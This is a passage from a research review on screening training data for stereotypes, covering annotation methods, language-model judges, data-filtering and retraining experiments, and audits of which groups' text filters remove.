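About 73% of the respondents were white and 75% lived in the United States. On the first form, they offered few stereotypes about white people, which Hu and Strout thought might reflect the make-up of the crowd. A few answers drew on other cultures, including one that women are not allowed out after eight in the evening. Hu and Strout concluded that the crowd was modestly useful, but only to a team willing to read many poor suggestions. They did not recommend their exact method.

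### Ways to ask the question

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and makes it easy to apply a discard rule. But each annotator decides how stereotyped an item must be to get a "yes", so two people may agree that one caption is worse than another and still disagree about whether to flag either.

**Ranking** avoids this problem. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, showed annotators four sentences at a time and asked which was the most stereotypical and which the least. If A is the most and D the least, the answer gives five comparisons: A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. Liu used 8,799 sets of four to cover 2,976 sentences, so each sentence appeared about 12 times, and an algorithm turned the comparisons into scores from −1 to 1. Scores computed separately from two annotators' answers had a correlation of 0.90. When Liu repeatedly split all the answers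 in half at random, the average correlation between the two halves' scores was 0.73.

This is good agreement for such a subjective question, but ranking doesn't give a team a cutoff, because one sentence in every set has to be the most stereotypical, even if all four are harmless. Ranking also takes more reading. At Liu's rate, 10,000 items would need about 30,000 sets, or about 120,000 sentences to read, compared with 30,000 if three annotators each read every item once. Ranking would probably be most useful for a smaller group of items that a first screen has marked as doubtful.

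**Written definitions** are meant to give annotators the same threshold for calling a text a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, define a stereotype by four parts: the group, the attribute, the relation between them, and the society in which people hold the belief. In "Bengalis eat rice and fish every day", the group is "Bengalis", the relation is "eat", and the attribute is "rice and fish every day". The society matters because a belief that is widespread in one country may be unfamiliar in another.

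Three annotators checked parts of the resulting dataset, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.91. These figures are much higher than most in this field, but the annotators had an easier task. They checked neutral facts, false statements and sentences that GPT-4o had written to contradict stereotypes, rather than looking for subtle stereotypes in ordinary writing.

A definition like this would also miss many biased descriptions. For the earlier caption about the "pretty blonde", an annotator would have nothing to enter for the attribute that women supposedly share. A team that wants to catch such captions would need to ask annotators a separate question about them.

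Training can include more than a definition. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) gave three annotators guidelines with examples and difficult cases, and a senior annotator settled the remaining conflicts. This process makes the labels more consistent, but it also gives more influence to whoever writes the guidelines and makes the final decisions. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes between prescriptive guidelines, which set out one interpretation for everyone to apply, and descriptive guidelines, which ask for annotators' own views. Reducing the answers to a single label makes sense under prescriptive guidelines, but under descriptive ones it discards the differences that the team set out to record.

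**Unanimous agreement** is a stricter way to combine answers. Sun (2026) used it in *From Language to Country to Valence* to build a bias test from Reddit posts in four languages. Three native speakers answered one multiple-choice question about each post, choosing either "no stereotype" or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. Sun kept a post only if all three chose the same kind of stereotype, which reduced 26,020 posts to 17,258.

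The positive options improve on asking whether text is offensive, because they let annotators record a flattering stereotype. Requiring all three flags suits Sun's purpose of collecting clear examples, but in a screen it lets most stereotyped items through, as in the first worked example.

### Language models as judges

Many teams now use language models for some of this work. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested three small models from 2024 with different styles of prompt. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the stereotypes and rarely mislabels other text as stereotyped. The best F1 for stereotypes was 0.57 out of 1. Gemma 2, one of the three models, reached 0.90 after further training on the researchers' own dataset.

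That score comes from test sentences of the same kind as the training data, so it could be much lower on other kinds of text. Two earlier detectors, trained by other teams on different data, scored only 0.43 and 0.50 on the same test. One of them labelled "Humans eat food" a stereotype.

Larger and newer models do better without special training. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels more closely than the other models tested, and its stated certainty was a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also read about 100 randomly chosen comments and found that about 2% were counter-stories, or personal accounts that challenge a stereotype, that the model had missed. They didn't check for missed stereotypes, but a screening team could do so by reading a random sample of the items that passed.

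*How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro as judges of whether AI agents' posts stereotyped humans. The models gave the same answer 90% of the time (kappa = 0.80). Gemini-3-Pro was more likely to count broad statements about people as stereotypes, even in descriptions of products.

A kappa of 0.80 is higher than most human teams achieve, but the models could still be wrong, because they may have learned to miss the same stereotypes by training on similar text. Choosing the model that agrees best with human annotators doesn't solve this. If three annotators see nothing wrong with the daughter in LIGHT who spends her days on chores, a model that imitates them perfectly will pass her description. Models make it affordable to ask several questions about every item, which would be expensive with people.

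### Whose judgement to record

Blodgett and colleagues suggest involving experts and people with experience of the harm language can cause. Members of a group may recognize a stereotype that others have never heard, and they bear the consequences if it stays in the data. Several recent teams have recruited annotators with this in mind. *BanglaBBQ* hired Bangladeshi students, and Sun assigned posts linked to a country to residents of that country.

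For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion in African American English, people from inside and outside the community labelled the same posts. Overall agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32. The researchers used the majority vote of only the insiders as the correct answer.

Insiders don't all agree with one another, however. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, predicted low agreement even within a community. One gay annotator can't speak for all gay people, and Sap and colleagues' results suggest that an annotator's beliefs may matter more than the group they belong to.

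The benefit of a diverse team also depends on the rule for discarding text. Suppose one of three annotators is Muslim and is the only one to recognize a stereotype about Muslims. Under a majority rule, the other two will outvote her and the text will be kept. If one flag were enough to discard a text, hers would remove it, but so would every mistaken flag from the other two. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 datasets that settle disagreements by simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and eight that hold meetings.

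Another option is to give some flags more weight than others. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues developed a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, using their demographic group as well as their own record. It then calculates the probability that an item really belongs in the category:

probability = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the probability that an item is stereotyped before anyone has read it, a is the probability of getting these answers if the item is stereotyped, and b is the probability of getting them if it is harmless. In the first worked example, 5% of items were stereotyped, and each annotator flagged 30% of stereotyped items and 2% of harmless ones. If one of three annotators flags an item, a is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 and b is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.019, so the item has a 29% chance of being stereotyped. With two flags, the chance is 89%. If the only flag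 comes from someone who wrongly flags 10% of harmless items, the chance is 7%.

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues report that their method inferred the correct labels more accurately than the alternatives they tested. But the method estimates annotators' reliability without a set of correct answers to check against, and it starts from the majority vote. If a few annotators regularly notice a stereotype that the others miss, the method may treat their flags as errors and give them less weight. It also assumes that each item has one true label, which is doubtful when people disagree because their values differ.

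Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for such subjective questions and suggest that models learn from the whole range of answers. A screen still has to keep or discard each item, but a team can save every annotator's answer and some information about the annotators so that others can later apply a different rule for what to keep.

### The strain of reading

People who screen text may have to read a lot of upsetting material. The research assistants who labelled the Gab posts read an average of about 5,100 each. Captions and descriptions of invented characters are usually much milder, but even a low rate of demeaning items adds up over thousands of readings. Sap and colleagues note that moderating content can cause moderators significant psychological harm, but that full automation also has risks.

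The usual precautions are warnings and the right to stop. Nangia and colleagues labelled their tasks as potentially offensive and paid at least $15 an hour. Sun warned workers that the posts might distress them and told them they could decline to answer or leave without penalty. But Sun paid them for completing the task, so someone who needed the money might have felt pressure to continue. Annotators for *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* also received mental health resources. None of these studies reports measuring how the work affected people.

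The strain complicates the case for recruiting annotators from the groups that the text describes. A Muslim annotator who reads that Muslims are terrorists is reading about herself, and she will see more of this material if the team matches annotators to items more closely. A team could reduce her exposure by having a language model remove the openly abusive items first. She would then judge the subtler ones, where her knowledge is most useful.

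## Retraining experiments: filtered against unfiltered data

In a retraining experiment, researchers train the same model twice, once on all the data and once without the suspect items. They should keep everything else the same, including the starting model, the training settings and the tests. If the second model is less biased, removing those items is a likely reason.

A model trained on filtered data may show less bias partly because the dataset is smaller, since a model that trains on less text may learn less of everything, including biases. A careful team therefore trains another model on the unfiltered data after removing the same number of randomly chosen harmless items. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce somewhat different models. Repeating each run several times shows how large these differences are.

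Few of the experiments below have all of these controls. The experiments that removed text used a program to choose what to remove, so they are only indirect evidence about screening by people.

### Why fine-tuning needs its own control

Most research groups can't afford to train a large model from scratch. They usually start with a model already pretrained on a huge collection of general text and **fine-tune** it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset.

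Comparing a model before fine-tuning with the same model after fine-tuning on cleaned data doesn't show whether the cleaning reduced bias, because fine-tuning on the original data might have improved the bias score just as much. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, uncleaned news articles can change how a model writes about people. Görge and colleagues criticize several earlier studies for relying on this comparison.

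Görge and colleagues therefore recommend testing three models: the pretrained one, one fine-tuned on the original data and one fine-tuned on the cleaned data. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored −4.75 before fine-tuning on RedditBias, a test on which 0 means no measured bias. It scored about −1.5 after fine-tuning on the cleaned data and −1.16 after fine-tuning on the original data. Without the model fine-tuned on the original data, which scored slightly better, the improvement could have been credited to the cleaning.

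### Removing opinions from ConceptNet

An early filtering experiment used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts collected from both web volunteers and expert sources. Each entry links two terms, as in "American is a citizen of America". Some entries express prejudice, such as one that links "lawyer" to "dishonest".

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied how such entries affect COMeT, a model that generates new entries in the same style. Its developers built it by fine-tuning GPT, an early language model, on ConceptNet. When Mehrabi and colleagues prompted it for what various groups cause, its outputs included "poverty" for Mexicans and "terrorism" for Muslims.

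To filter the data, the researchers hid the group names in the entries and ran two classifiers on the text. One measured sentiment, or how positive or negative the wording was, and the other measured **regard**, or how favourably a text portrays a group. They kept only neutral entries, so the filter was meant to remove "British people are brilliant" as well as "lawyers are dishonest". They then retrained COMeT on the filtered data and compared it with the original.

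| Share of COMeT's statements | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral according to the sentiment classifier | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral according to the regard classifier | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to crowd workers | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to crowd workers | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The classifiers scored the filtered and unfiltered models almost the same, even though the filtered model should have had an advantage because the same classifiers were used to filter its data. Crowd workers rated about 1,000 statements from each model and found a larger improvement, of nearly five percentage points. Their ratings are the better evidence because they were independent of the filter.

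The model trained on filtered data also produced a smaller share of valid statements. Nearly all of the decline was in statements about nationalities, where the valid share fell from 41% to 30%, and religions, where it fell from 56% to 45%. Statements about professions were as good as before. Mehrabi and colleagues did not train a model on data with the same number of entries removed at random, so it is unclear whether quality fell because the opinionated entries were gone or because there was less training data.

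The most puzzling result is that 37% of the statements from COMeT were positive or negative by sentiment, with or without the filter. About 95% of ConceptNet's own entries about these groups were neutral, so the filter had little to remove. GPT's pretraining is one likely source of the extra opinion. Another is the test, in which COMeT generated ten endings for each of 34 relations. Some of these relations, such as "causes", probably draw more judgement than a typical ConceptNet entry does.

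### How well the classifiers worked

The classifiers also made many mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the classifiers' labels with crowd workers' labels for a sample of ConceptNet entries. In the table, recall is the share of the entries workers considered biased that a classifier found, and precision is the share of the entries it labelled biased that workers also considered biased.

| Classifier | Prejudice, recall | Prejudice, precision | Favouritism, recall | Favouritism, precision |
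|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 70% | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 26% | 53% | 38% | 53% |

When the regard classifier labelled an entry prejudiced, it was wrong about two times out of three by the workers' standard. The researchers had made sure the sample contained plenty of biased entries, so precision on ConceptNet as a whole was probably even lower, and much of what the filter removed may have been harmless.

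The workers' labels are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites. Workers agreed more about bias in COMeT's output (0.64 for the unfiltered model and 0.65 for the filtered one) than about its quality (0.48 and 0.50).

Mehrabi and colleagues also measured disparity, or how much the neutral share varied from group to group. It fell slightly overall. For religion, however, the variance measured by sentiment rose from 69 to 104, which means a typical religious group's neutral share went from about 8 percentage points away from the average to about 10. Measured by regard, disparity between religious groups shrank a little. A filter can therefore make a model more neutral on average while widening the gaps between some groups, though whether the gaps appear to widen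 can depend on the classifier.

### The Fraunhofer pipeline

Görge and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, ran a more thorough experiment in 2025. They used Small Heap, a collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles with about 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). None of this text was written for a dataset, so its stereotypes may differ from those in crowdsourced text.

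The researchers cleaned the data for gender, age and religion separately, but trained models only on the version cleaned for gender. For the gender version, they first used lists of 142 male and 142 female words to find 509,658 sentences that mentioned gender. About 72% of the gendered words in these sentences were male.

Next, a small language model read each of these sentences and marked possible stereotypes. A larger model then noted features of the wording, such as whether the sentence was about one person or a whole group. A formula turned these features into a score for how strong the stereotype was, and the team removed sentences that scored above a cutoff.

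The two-step detector was right on 93% of 237 simple sentences from StereoSet and 79.9% of 134 sentences from Small Heap. The Small Heap figure could be too high, because the researchers picked the cutoff that worked best on those same sentences. But they had also chosen sentences on which detectors disagreed, and these may be harder than average.

The detector could also miss stereotypes because it skipped any sentence without a word from the lists and could not connect "She is a woman" with "They are known to be bad drivers" in the next sentence. The researchers report many false alarms too, partly because the detector had trouble with sentences that reject a stereotype.

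The filter removed 13,452 sentences, or 2.6% of those that mentioned gender. The team then **swapped gendered words** in many of the remaining sentences. They used a form of counterfactual data augmentation in which the new sentence replaces the original instead of joining it. They tried two methods:

- The simple method replaced male words with female ones in about half of the eligible sentences. It changed 189,667 sentences, and a human reviewer found only 40% of a sample of its decisions correct.
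- The checked method skipped sentences about politics and history, and used a language model to choose suitable words and check the result. It changed 80,279 sentences, and the reviewer found 77% of its decisions correct.

The checked method reduced the male share of gendered words from 72% to about 58%. The simple method probably overcorrected, leaving the words about 62% female. Görge and colleagues report that its result was 12 percentage points from an even split but don't say in which direction. However, changing one male word in each of 189,667 sentences would have been enough to end the male majority.

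### Scores on the standard tests

The team fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows four versions of each model. The best score is 0 on RedditBias and BBQ and 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs. On HONEST, which measures hurtful completions, lower is better.

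| Model | Fine-tuning data | RedditBias | HONEST | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | −1.42 | 0.158 | 0.525 | 0.012 |
| | Original | −1.17 | 0.182 | 0.513 | 0.002 |
| | Filtered, simple swaps | −1.43 | 0.178 | 0.566 | 0.080 |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | −1.52 | 0.197 | 0.538 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | −1.24 | 0.208 | 0.638 | 0.112 |
| | Original | −0.80 | 0.146 | 0.644 | 0.065 |
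| | Filtered, simple swaps | −1.20 | 0.148 | 0.613 | 0.059 |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | −1.08 | 0.159 | 0.616 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
| | Original | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
| | Filtered, simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

The two kinds of cleaned data, three models and four tests give 24 combinations. The models trained on cleaned data did better than the pretrained models in 17 of them, but better than the models trained on the original data in only eight. A team that compared them only with the pretrained models could easily have reported that cleaning the data worked.

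Many of the differences are small, and Görge and colleagues used a single random seed, so some may be due to chance. They also fine-tuned the models on an earlier version of Small Heap in which other researchers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones such as "they". Those results were mixed too. Qwen had its best RedditBias score with that data, −1.00, but also by far its worst BBQ score, 0.196.

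Cleaning did not make the models noticeably less capable. Fine-tuning on the original data lowered the largest model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from 60% to 54%. Fine-tuning on the cleaned data instead gave a score of about 54–55%, so the loss came from fine-tuning rather than cleaning.

### What the models wrote about jobs

The researchers also designed a simpler test, which shows a clearer effect. They gave the models openings such as "The nurse is a" for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones, and collected 100 completions of each. They report how far the split between male and female words was from even, and in which direction. The table converts those figures into the percentage of gendered words that were female.

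| Model | Fine-tuning data | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 78% | 36% |
| | Original | 85% | 29% |
| | Filtered, simple swaps | 98% | 85% |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | 95% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 73% | 25% |
| | Original | 72% | 19% |
| | Filtered, simple swaps | 88% | 59% |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | 87% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 71% | 21% |
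| | Original | 60% | 20% |
| | Filtered, simple swaps | 85% | 64% |
| | Filtered, checked swaps | 74% | 47% |

The cleaned data made all three models use more female words for every kind of job. For the male jobs, the checked swaps brought the two Llama models close to an even split. For the female jobs, the cleaned data made the stereotype stronger. This is unsurprising because the swaps could turn "He is an engineer" into "She is an engineer", but never "She is a nurse" into "He is a nurse".

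The gap between the two kinds of job shrank. For the largest model, it was 40 percentage points after training on the original data and 27 after training on the data with checked swaps. The link between gender and occupation therefore seems to have weakened somewhat, although the model also came to favour female words generally. For Qwen, the gap probably narrowed partly because the figure for female jobs was so close to 100% that it could hardly rise further.

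The filter's contribution is unknown because the team did not train a model on data that had only been filtered. The swaps changed six to 14 times as many sentences as the filter removed, so they probably account for most of the effect.

### Filtering before pretraining

Some researchers have avoided the problem of the starting model by training small models from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models on about 100 million words, including speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. One training run took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT, an older model with a similar design.

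Classifiers labelled 3.4% of the sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and found that the vast majority were correctly labelled, containing slurs or very aggressive language. They then trained models on different versions of the collection and measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

Removing all the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and made the model slightly worse at language tasks. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much. This control, which the COMeT experiment lacked, suggests that the reduction in bias depended on the content of the deleted sentences, not just their number.

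In another version, a language model rewrote the toxic sentences in milder terms. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced the model's own biases. The milder versions may also have kept the stereotypes. For example, a rewrite could remove the swearing from an insult about women drivers but keep the claim that they can't drive.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested counterfactual data augmentation for gender, which made the collection about 59% larger. Bias fell much more than when they duplicated the same number of random sentences, and the results were similar in four runs with different random seeds. They do not report repeated runs for the removal of toxic sentences, so that result is less certain. They recommend checking any promising method on larger models.

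For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues had 524 crowd workers change the gender, race or age of people mentioned in short texts. The workers produced 98,583 rewrites, including one that changed Queen Victoria to King Victor throughout a paragraph. The researchers used these to train a rewriting model, which then altered the training data for a new language model, FairBERTa. They compared FairBERTa with RoBERTa, which has the same design.

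The fairest comparison is between the two smaller versions, which the team trained in the same way on 16 gigabytes of text. HolisticBias tests whether a model treats descriptions of different groups differently. On this test, the share of comparisons with a significant difference fell from 36% to 20% for gender, from 27% to 24% for race, and from 43% to 39% for age. The two versions performed almost the same on ordinary language tasks.

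But on CrowS-Pairs, where 50% is ideal, the smaller FairBERTa scored 63% for age, while RoBERTa scored 51%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that bias tests sometimes contradict one another. They also rewrote text rather than discarding it, so their results show that changing the data before pretraining can help, but not that deleting flagged items would.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives a reason not to filter at this stage. The researchers added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a much cleaner training collection. The more they added, the more toxic the models' writing became. But after they steered the trained models away from toxic output, the ones that had seen more 4chan text were less toxic, at least up to a point. The researchers suggest that these models represented toxicity more clearly internally, which made it easier to suppress.

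That experiment tested toxic language, and its results may not hold for politely worded stereotypes. Still, they mean that the best training data for a model may depend on what its developers do later. A team that will release a model without further training has more reason to remove toxic text than a team that plans to steer it.

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) proposes filtering by regard on a much larger scale. It suggests including fewer negative texts about a group so that a corpus does not, for example, describe white people as racists too often. Görge and colleagues point out that this work did not test how the filtering affects models.

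### Why filtering often had little effect

The most likely explanation for the weak results is that the models were already biased before fine-tuning. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. If a model learned in pretraining to associate nurses with women, leaving a few thousand stereotypes out of the fine-tuning data won't undo that association. The model would need to be trained on examples that contradict it.

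Research on a different kind of bias supports this. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,442 requests that each had many possible answers. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, one model said "Monarch" every time. The researchers then put each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the model usually gave the same answer in these situations too, and shallow if it did not.

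Vo and colleagues followed one model's training from start to finish. The model showed a deep preference on 9.8% of the requests after pretraining and on 10.8% after the first round of fine-tuning, while shallow preferences rose from 8% to 25%. Further fine-tuning to make the answers more varied reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. The researchers could trace only a small fraction of the preferences to a single training example, so deleting individual items would probably not have prevented most of them. A model could plausibly learn a preference for monarch butterflies and a stereotype about people in the same way, from many small repetitions.

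A second explanation is that filters, like annotators, judge items one at a time and so leave patterns across the whole dataset intact. Traits can also pass from one model to another through generated text that looks harmless. The job test fits this explanation, because the models' results changed when the researchers changed the balance of male and female words. But the same change did not consistently improve scores on the standard tests, so the explanation is incomplete.

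Detector errors probably mattered most in the COMeT experiment, where one classifier missed three-quarters of the prejudiced entries and most of the entries flagged by the other were not prejudiced. Detector errors may also help explain why Trhlik and colleagues had better results, since their classifiers targeted slurs and aggression, which are easier to recognize than stereotypes. But their experiment also differed in model size, data and training stage, so it can't show which of these made the difference. To find out, someone would have to apply the same filter before pretraining and again before fine-tuning.

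The last explanation is that **the tests are weak**. CrowS-Pairs contains many faulty items, and Nangia and colleagues warn that a low score on it does not guarantee a model free of stereotypes. A single score can also hide changes that cancel out, such as less bias about engineers and more about nurses. But weak tests can't be the whole reason, because Trhlik and colleagues found a benefit using CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. More likely, the tests can detect a large change in a model but are too noisy to detect the small one that a light filter produces.

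### From machine filters to human flags

None of these experiments used human flags to decide which items to remove, but some of the findings should still apply. A pretrained model starts with the same biases whether a person or a program filters the new data, and an experiment with human flags would need the same controls.

Other findings depend on what the filter catches. Annotators may recognize a stereotype in a character description that a sentiment classifier would classify as neutral, so a human screen could work better than the ConceptNet filter. It could also remove less, because Mehrabi and colleagues discarded flattering statements as well as hostile ones, while annotators who look only for offensive text will leave most of the flattering ones in.

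Removing openly toxic sentences, which annotators are also likely to flag, had the clearest benefit. But that benefit appeared in models trained from scratch, and teams often use crowdsourced datasets to fine-tune existing models. The evidence that filtering helps is therefore weakest for fine-tuning, where human screening is most common.

A team could test its own screen with a fairly small experiment. If annotators have flagged 300 of 10,000 captions, the team could fine-tune one model on all 10,000, another on the 9,700 that passed, and a third on the 9,700 left after removing 300 unflagged captions at random. It could train each model five times, for 15 runs in all, and compare how the models describe people in new photographs. If the models trained on the screened captions are less biased than both other groups, by more than runs within a group differ from each other, the screening probably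 helped. The team can do this only if it keeps the flagged captions in a separate file, because it can't train the first model without them.

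## Audits of what filtering removes

Screening can also discard harmless or valuable text about a group because it resembles biased text. As in the first worked example, a strict rule can discard more harmless items than stereotyped ones. These losses may matter little if they are spread evenly, but researchers who audit automated filters have found that some groups lose more than others.

### Text that resembles biased text

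People who describe discrimination often have to repeat the insult. Suppose a worker writes a character who says "The guard called me a thief because I'm Roma." The sentence contains a stereotype about Roma people, but the speaker is objecting to it. On one neighbourhood social network, both moderation algorithms and other users disproportionately flagged users' descriptions of experiencing racism.

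Filters can also remove text that quotes a stereotype in order to criticize it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies to hateful posts. One reply explained that the claim that Jews are greedy comes from medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 wrongly marked 9%. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the language models' errors.

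Reclaimed slurs are slurs that some members of the targeted group use among themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 test in which four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. In the paper's own tests of five newer and older systems in 11 languages, 51 of the 55 system-language combinations did worse than individual native speakers at telling harmful statements from harmless ones with similar wording.

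Some of these posts may have no agreed answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* collected labels from 21 people in the targeted communities on 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa, and it was hardly better when annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group.

Audits have studied dialect the longest. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who knew a tweet's dialect were less likely to label it offensive, so part of the problem came from the information annotators were given.

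Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used four methods to make GPT-2's output less toxic, all of which relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. With one method, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, roughly doubled on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans and rose more than fourfold on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". According to Xu and colleagues, the models learned to avoid dialect and mentions of minorities because annotators had misread dialect as toxic and many of the toxic comments were about minorities.

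The problem persists in newer tests. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that a widely used classifier rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English.

### The 2026 audit

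In the broadest recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for cleaning text before pretraining. Hatebase is a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs, and Shutterstock is a list of sexual words. Dolma is a toxicity classifier named after the dataset it helped to clean, and HateBERT is a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. Guardrails don't remove training data, but they can suppress text about the same groups a second time.

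The researchers took English sentences from about 103,000 documents in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and picked out mentions of gender and world regions. The table shows the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged under 1% of sentences for every group.

| Sentences about | Shutterstock | Dolma | Hatebase | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
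|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 15.1% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

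Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups. This is true of the guardrails, but Shutterstock is the only filter with a large gap for all three groups the researchers emphasize: transgender people, women and Central Americans. Hatebase flagged men and women equally often and transgender people less often than cisgender people.

The researchers describe the percentages as shares of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show how much of all the text about a group a filter would remove. Suppose the filters flag 500 of 10,000 sentences about men, 250 of them by the Shutterstock filter, and 400 of 10,000 about women, 240 by the Shutterstock filter. Shutterstock's rate would be 50% for men and 60% for women, although it had removed slightly more sentences about men. The researchers' description can't be quite right,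 however, because the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%. They would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter.

The harm from filtering also depends on the content of the flagged sentences. When 99% of the sentences about a region contain a word from a sexual vocabulary list, many probably come from pornography or escort advertisements. The audit does not separate these from text such as health advice for transgender people, whose removal would be a much greater loss.

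To check the systems' decisions, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma flagged only explained how doctors examine warts. The students' reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54), the representation of a group (37) and first-person testimony (16).

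These figures probably overstate how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students also agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46). Even so, a careful reader might keep a large share of the flagged sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues call the overall effect "epistemic erasure". They argue that filters and guardrails reduce harm but also determine whose experiences a model can learn about and discuss. They want the makers of word lists to publish how often the lists flag text about each group, and they want builders to consult the groups concerned.

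### How much of each group's text disappears

Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), comes closer to measuring actual removal. They found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five Common Crawl samples, looked up the people's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

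| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

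The Shutterstock filter removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate for men, which supports the later audit's finding about gender. But it removed so little overall that women's share of the mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The last two filters, which keep documents that resemble supposedly high-quality text, removed far more mentions, especially of men. They are poor substitutes for a screen, though, because they left in most of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

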